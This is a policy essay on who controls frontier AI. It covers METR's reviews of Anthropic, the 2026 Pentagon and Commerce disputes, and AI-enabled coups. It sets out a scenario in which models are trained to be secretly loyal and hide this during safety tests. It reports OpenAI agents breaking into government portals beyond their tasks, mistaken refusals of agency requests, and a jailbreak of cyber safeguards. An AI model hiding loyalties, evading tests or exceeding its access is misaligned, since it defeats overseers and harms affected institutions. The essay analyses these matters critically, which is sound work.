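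Handing the decisions to a public agency might not help either. An agency that keeps its criteria secret and hears no appeals leaves the people it affects no better off than a company would. Public bodies can also have close ties to developers. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at Bletchley, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

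So the member of parliament's complaint is mainly about whether the people affected by a decision have any power over whoever makes it, and private ownership isn't essential to it.

### Four premises

The argument for calling this unsafe goes as follows:

1. Decisions about frontier models put many people at risk.
2. A few companies make these decisions.
3. The people at risk can't check, contest or reverse them.
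4. Exposure to decisions like these is itself a danger.

If all four are true, the arrangement is unsafe even in a year when nobody gets hurt.

Releases so far have caused no catastrophe, and withholding a useful model can also do harm. A hospital without the flaw-finding model, for example, may leave security holes that an attacker finds first. A sceptic could raise these points against the first premise, but they support it, because people bear a risk whichever way the company decides.

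Developers have also warned about the risk. Görgen reports that Anthropic spent about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus on risk factors, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Lawyers put every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the incidents of 2026 are better evidence. According to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June, and others got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice the US intrusions until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. None of these incidents was a disaster, but the institutions hadn't agreed to be involved.

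As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027, and argues that the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest.

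But these companies don't decide alone. Austin describes how President Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down, so a company that wants to go slower may not be free to. Austin's own version of the premise is more accurate, because she blames "a handful of executives and officials". Including officials does little to weaken the argument, since most people have no more say over a private meeting at the White House than over a board meeting. It makes it harder, though, to assume that giving officials more power would solve the problem.

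### What outsiders can check

A company could object to the third premise by saying that many people hold it to account. Customers can leave, employees can resign or talk to reporters, injured people can sue, and regulators can investigate. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several AI companies in 2026, though Austin points out that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then joined a presidential task force that manages the government's relationship with the same companies. These pressures are real, but it is hard for outsiders to know enough to apply them before anything goes wrong. For that knowledge, they depend on companies' safety policies and on reviews by independent experts.

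OpenAI's main policy of this kind, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that could cause "severe harm". By OpenAI's definition, that means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each provision of the April 2025 version allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They found no demands, the only one of the four categories that makes an action unavoidable.

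Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a person they designate, appoints the group's members, decides on resources for the work and can reject the group's advice. The chief executive can also decide without consulting the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions.

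Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with an MIT list of 24 kinds of AI risk. OpenAI prioritised testing in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The centralisation of power is on the MIT list, but OpenAI's framework allows testing for it without requiring it.

They are right that the text lets the chief executive override safety advice, but they overstate the point by adding that the chief executive co-leads the board committee. Altman joined that committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, but he left in September, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Hardly any company policy could meet their standard either, because a company can always rewrite its own policy. That is more a reason to want laws than a criticism of OpenAI in particular.

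A board may not be able to restrain a determined chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

Anthropic lets outsiders examine some of its claims. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports in 2026. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. One problem with the report was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

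METR's October review dealt with misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had said in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

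This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions, so the public got an unwelcome assessment.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirmed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could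 accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement still allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full study. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that METR had found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

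Byrne replied the same day, also under the heading *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy of the study by December 11. His request addresses Anthropic's stated worry, since a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic might still fear a leak, but that is a reason to share the study carefully rather than withhold it.

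Some critics think METR isn't much of a check. In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

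METR's reviews are too critical to dismiss as a favour to Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can fine the bank or close it, while METR can only publish a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic decides what to do about it. Anthropic's current safety policy gives the company a lot of discretion. It requires outside review only "in certain circumstances", and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found no hard commitments in it.

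Outsiders may have to wait months to learn of a gap in a company's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's August risk report, four months after it had closed.

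The third premise is therefore a little too strong. Outsiders can check some decisions, usually late and with the company's permission. They are much less able to contest a decision and can hardly ever reverse one.

### Danger or injustice

Someone could accept everything so far and still say that it describes an injustice rather than a danger. The subjects of a gentle and competent king live under an undemocratic government, but they may be safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have similar doubts about treating legitimacy as a matter of harm.

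One answer is that unchecked decisions are more likely to do harm. Nobody outside the company can catch a mistake, and a single mistake affects everyone at once. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different models, each with a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of the others. If all ten switch to one model with the same failure rate, they will still average one failure every ten days between them. But all ten will fail together about one day in 100, which would practically never happen with separate models (the chance is 0.01¹⁰). Kak made this argument about banks, citing warnings from American and British financial regulators about "single points of failure". Similarly, if one company wrongly concludes that a model is harmless, the error affects everyone exposed to the model.

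Under this answer, concentrated decision-making is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, but only to the extent that it makes harm more likely or more severe. The answer gives no reason to object to a sole developer that made no mistakes.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another by being able to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even without ever doing so. In later work he explains that interference is "arbitrary" when the person subject to it doesn't control it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives a cruel order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time.

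In the imagined release, the company gives the hospital full access to the flaw-finding model and might never withdraw it, but the hospital still depends on the company's goodwill. If the hospital's managers start to praise the company in public, or keep quiet about a fault, to stay on the list of approved customers, the company's power is affecting them even though no one has used it.

The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter object that this is a matter of probability. They would say that if the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave has nearly as much freedom as anyone else, and that if interference is more likely, the ordinary idea of freedom as the absence of interference already explains the problem. Pettit replies that a slave could then make himself free by flattering his master, since flattery makes interference less likely. It seems wrong to call that freedom,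 and the hospital's cautious managers are in a similar position.

Domination describes two of the five decisions well, access and refusals, because the company directly controls what people can do. It fits a risky release less well, because the danger to a hospital patient comes from a criminal who uses the model, and the company may have no wish to interfere with the patient. Pettit thinks a state also dominates its citizens unless they share control over it, so a government agency with secret criteria would fail his test just as a company would.

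The critic is therefore partly right. A person can live under someone else's power and be in no danger, and calling that "unsafe" stretches the word. If the fourth premise is a claim about danger, it holds only where unchecked power makes harm more likely, as it probably does with frontier models. The remaining complaint is about freedom, and calling it that doesn't make it less serious.

The name can still matter, because safety law tends to focus on defective products. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act borrows from product regulation and concentrates on particular uses, after developers have chosen a model's design and capabilities, which leaves control over those earlier choices "comparatively underexamined". The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states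 and enterprises. That seems likely to make the problem worse, since it would draw attention away from the executives who control those systems.

### From replaceable staff to seized power

A company can dominate people without overthrowing a government. Forethought's report explains how a small group, or even one person, already in a position of authority could use AI to take control of a country, including an established democracy. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought stressed that the AI of April 2025 was far less capable than this. Models have become much better at hacking since then, but no army yet has robots that can replace its soldiers.

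Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 is a small corporate example of how much staff can matter. If AI can do all this work, and its developers have trained it to obey one person, that person no longer has to persuade anyone to cooperate.

From there, a company and a government could take different routes. The company's route relies on secrecy:

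1. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. With no human engineers left, nobody notices.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor and hides it during safety tests.
4. The armed forces buy the company's models to run drones and robots, because no rival's are as good. Outside inspectors, who have weaker AI, don't find the hidden loyalty.
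5. The chief executive orders the machines to take over.

A head of state could act more openly. A popular president might install AI systems throughout the government and require them to put presidential instructions first. If officials resigned in protest, AI could replace them too. During a crisis, the army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule about which comes first. If the president then gave an illegal order, enough robots might obey for a coup to succeed. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

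Either leader could also use exclusive access to the most capable models, for instance to hack into military systems others built or to design weapons in secret. Once in power, the new ruler would have little reason to fear strikes or disobedience and could replace even the allies who had helped.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each of the five steps in the company's route had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. That would be very high for an event this bad, and this is only one route. But nobody has good grounds for those numbers, and the steps aren't equally plausible. The first has perhaps begun. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one of AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic is that its Claude models now "lead"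 26% of AI development tasks. That is still a long way from replacing the engineers. On hidden loyalties, Forethought says that researchers have trained models to deceive users, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will also improve.

Its remedies are useful even to someone who thinks a coup is very unlikely. It recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups, let several independent groups test them, and audit them for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

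Forethought also wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no single group has them alone. But this also carries a risk. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at cyberattacks. It argues that as such abilities spread to competitors and eventually to open models, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment.

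### The developers' answers

Developers concede some of this. In October 2026 Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He admitted to some mistakes and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society" and that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day.

Amodei then defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, but only if it is at the frontier, because rivals can ignore a company with weaker models. He listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, its strict biological safeguards and its dispute with the Pentagon. Calvin listed contrary examples, including Anthropic's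 huge purchases of computing power and its decision to drop earlier promises that it would slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

His record is a good answer to people who think Anthropic uses its power badly, but not to the member of parliament, who objects to Anthropic having that power. The strategy even requires Anthropic to remain one of the few companies that decide. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic gave up its place, a less careful company would take it and the public would have no more say than before. That is probably true, and it means no single company can fix the problem by behaving well or leaving the field.

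Laws that bind every company could do more. White wrote to Byrne that Amodei wants some, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, so that people remain involved in its development. But Anthropic has also tried to influence what such laws say. Mowshowitz writes that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

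Altman gives a different answer in his remark about accepting "some bad things". He thinks looser safeguards give people more agency, so a company that refuses less also decides less on their behalf. Austin doesn't address this part of the remark, although it has some merit. A voter who wants arguments about a ballot measure gains some control when the model stops refusing to provide them. But other people bear part of the risk. Altman didn't ask the hospital's patients whether they accept it, and they get no extra agency when a stranger can use the model to break into their records.

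Austin concludes that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre building, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls show that executives and officials are out of step with public opinion, but a decision against that opinion isn't necessarily undemocratic, since voters also elect governments to use their judgment. Her objection to private meetings and voluntary promises, such as the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, doesn't depend on the polls.

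Even an American regulator that met all three of her conditions would represent only Americans. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August of the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. OpenAI has since apologised, but Australians can't vote for anyone who could make it do better next time.

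## Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026

If company executives make risky decisions that nobody outside can overrule, an obvious remedy is to let the government overrule them. The US government overruled Anthropic twice in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Then, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models.

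### Two restrictions on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed uses that ordinary customers' terms didn't, such as offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding that they should. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She notes that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

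In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept these two. On January 9, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

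Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the agencies that cut Anthropic off within days. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stood.

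### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce those laws. A company that adds its own rules takes decisions away from people whom voters can replace. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces. The member of parliament made much the same complaint about the imagined release.

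A commander also can't stop mid-operation to check a supplier's terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeal ruling at length, says media reports connected this to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

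The Pentagon also worried about training. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to know everything it has learned. A company with strong moral views could secretly train a model to fail on missions the company disapproved of, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. Forethought's coup scenario also involves an army that buys models with loyalties it can't detect. Anyone who finds that scenario plausible can't easily dismiss the Pentagon's worry, though it applies to every AI supplier.

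The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, agreeing to the restrictions would have changed little in practice, but the Pentagon would still have had to accept that a supplier can set them.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. His warning resembles a helicopter maker's load limit. The maker knows how its product fails, and a customer who ignores the limit may get people killed.

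His objection to surveillance was different. He feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its users intended, but also that it would be too effective. Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but reading and cross-referencing everyone's used to take more staff than any agency had.

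The Pentagon's argument is much stronger against this second objection. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority to say that surveillance law is inadequate, because that is a political judgment, even if it is correct.

A supplier can still decline to sell for a political reason. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many others who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. So Anthropic could refuse to help the military, but it couldn't stop the military from doing anything lawful. Such a refusal isn't a veto as long as another company will do the work. If all the frontier developers refused, they would have something close to a veto, which is possible because there are so few of them.

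These positions are compatible up to a point, since Anthropic and the Pentagon may each refuse a sale on the other's terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The lawsuits were about whether the government could also treat the company as a threat to national security.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One case went to Lin in San Francisco. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole power to review designations under the second law.

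| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
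| Notice to Anthropic | Officials had to give it beforehand | Officials could give it afterwards |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found the government's evidence thin. It rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures, but the record contained no discussion of them.

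The government's account of the danger also changed. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, the government instead cited the risk that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

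Lin then had to decide whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin pointed out that nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk during two years under the same restrictions, when the company obtained a Top Secret clearance. Lin also noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. That statement was also Anthropic's final refusal, one day before the deadline, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because it says the risk rose partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

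Michael's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model even though it is part of the Pentagon, according to news reports that Lin cites.

Hegseth's alternative threat, to force Anthropic to supply the military, raised similar doubts. Some senators called it "incoherent" to threaten this while labeling the company a risk, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The two threats are less contradictory than they sound, because a customer that depends on an unreliable supplier can try either to control it or to drop it. But the threat to force supply is hard to reconcile with a suspicion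 of sabotage, since few armies would make a suspected saboteur keep supplying them.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the designation itself. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

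Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon under the 2018 law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch for Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

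That is a reasonable answer to Lin's point about testing. The Pentagon can reject a new version it dislikes, but then it has to keep using an old one while its enemies upgrade. But Katsas's reading covers too many companies. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them could fall under a definition that ignores motive. In practice, the secretary would choose which ones to designate.

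Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a similar reason. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage". She warned that under a broader reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### Do the rulings conflict?

The two rulings don't conflict on the meaning of the two laws. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's (2026) summary of the filing. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A company that is not a saboteur can still supply a product that might not do what the buyer wants.

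The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because they describe the same officials in the same week quite differently. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for what officials did, while the D.C. Circuit found that they acted because of the contract. Lin also saw no emergency that excused the lack of notice, but the D.C. Circuit did. Both rulings can stand because the courts weren't judging exactly the same acts. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

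Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the ban on civilian agencies and on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, while the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

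### Who called what unsafe

Anthropic considered two uses of Claude unsafe. Michael objected to the model itself, which he called unsafe because Anthropic might change it. Trump said Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk. Lin's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the dispute as being about whether the Pentagon or a private company decides what Claude can safely do.

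If "unsafe" refers to harmful outputs and actions, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons is an ordinary safety measure. A model that picks the wrong target kills people, and OpenAI's models showed in July how far an agent can stray from its task. But the Pentagon can also call the restriction unsafe in this sense, because a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment may get people killed too. Surveillance is a harder case because Claude would be adding to the state's capabilities, and people who trust the state to follow the law may not regard lawful surveillance as harm.

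The complaint about censorship and slant fits less well, although Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The restrictions were in terms that both sides could read, and they limited what the military could do with Claude rather than Claude's opinions. Hidden training would be a form of slant, but the government produced no evidence of any. A better example is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These were ordinary mistaken refusals, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

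Both sides have a good complaint about too few people holding power. The government can object that a few Anthropic executives set limits on the armed forces that no voter had approved. Anthropic can object that the two uses it prohibited would concentrate power by letting Claude replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. That may be a good reason for restrictions, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should write them.

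### The directive of June 12

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models, Anthropic announced that the government had told it to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in America, including those employed by Anthropic.

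Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak that got around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, but this account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company the directive restricted.

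Anthropic responded by turning off both models for everyone, including Americans, though other models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult. Greenberg Traurig points out that customers had built the models into sales platforms, coding tools and agents that send requests automatically, so a company might have to work out the nationality of everyone whose work reached the models through them.

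The government's concern could have been serious. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so a reliable jailbreak might have given the public much of what Anthropic reserved for selected users. Officials may also have had good reason to act within days and to avoid publishing the details, because a description of a jailbreak can teach people to use it. They could still have explained the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, and a company can't easily fix a flaw that nobody has described to it in detail.

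But the directive didn't fit this danger well. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, while a network defender at a British hospital would lose a tool she used lawfully. The stated reason also doesn't explain the order on Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with some safeguards lifted. Officials may also have had a broader worry about foreign access to such models.

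In this dispute, the government called Fable 5 unsafe because it might make attackers more capable. Anthropic didn't deny that a flaw might exist, but it disputed the size of the risk. Nobody accused the model of political slant, but people who object to safeguards that block lawful requests have even more reason to object to the shutdown, which blocked all of them.

The member of parliament would have the strongest complaint, because foreign customers lost access through a decision by officials they couldn't vote for, under criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic could in principle have restored access for Americans by finding a way to check nationality. Everyone else's access depended on the Commerce Department lifting or narrowing its directive.

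### Company control and executive control

Moving these decisions from a company to the executive branch didn't put them in many more hands:

| | Anthropic's restrictions | The Pentagon's designations | The June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company's leaders | Hegseth, relying on a memorandum by the contract's negotiator | Commerce Department officials |
| Reasons | Given in emails and public statements | Given to Anthropic only after it had sued | According to Anthropic, not given in written detail |
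| Way out | Buy from another supplier | Go to court | Persuade the Commerce Department, or go to court |
| Who lost something | The military | Anthropic, and at first its partners and civilian agencies | Every user of the two models |

How easily a decision can be contested matters, as well as how many people make it. The Pentagon's designations were easier to contest than Anthropic's restrictions, because nobody could have taken Anthropic to court simply for choosing the wrong restrictions. The government had to hand over its memorandum and defend it before four judges, two of whom ruled against it. Lin suspended one designation 17 days after Anthropic sued.

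How much protection a company gets depends on which law officials choose. According to Lawfare, the 2018 law normally involves a council of several agencies, 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Under § 3252, the Pentagon handles the whole process itself, and the government can block judicial review by limiting disclosure of its decision. The 2018 law protected Anthropic less than it appears to, because Hegseth claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice. The D.C. Circuit excused this because Anthropic later got to respond and its response did not change the outcome. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Export controls give companies even less protection, because the statute that the Commerce Department usually relies on exempts its decisions from most of the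 ordinary court review that Anthropic used against the Pentagon.

Another drawback of government control is that nobody can switch to another government, whereas the Pentagon could leave Anthropic for a competitor. If the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" from every supplier and can designate those that refuse, the secretary's policy replaces the policies of several companies. That may be right for the military's own operations, which are meant to have a single chain of command. It is a riskier way to decide whether a model is reliable enough to kill people, because no supplier is in a position to refuse if the secretary is wrong.

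AI companies may also become less willing to criticise the Pentagon. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI said that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

Officials, unlike executives, answer to voters, however indirectly. Americans can vote out a president whose defence secretary abuses his power, and Congress can change the law in the meantime. It could, for example, ban the two disputed uses or expressly allow them, so that neither Amodei nor Hegseth would settle the question alone. But the people most exposed to these decisions had no part in either dispute. Anthropic could sue over its contracts and its reputation, while an American whom Claude might one day help to watch had nothing to sue over, and the foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no vote.

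## Restricting dangerous models and concentrating control

A government that wants to keep dangerous models away from criminals can license the companies that build them, or let those companies choose their own customers. Both make misuse harder, but they also give whoever issues the licences or picks the customers power over everyone else. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power, but nobody can take the model back from a criminal. The hospital's network defender and the member of parliament may therefore want remedies that make each other's problem worse.

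### Howard's case against licensing

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their development. Responding in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued against licensing when few governments had considered it. He pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

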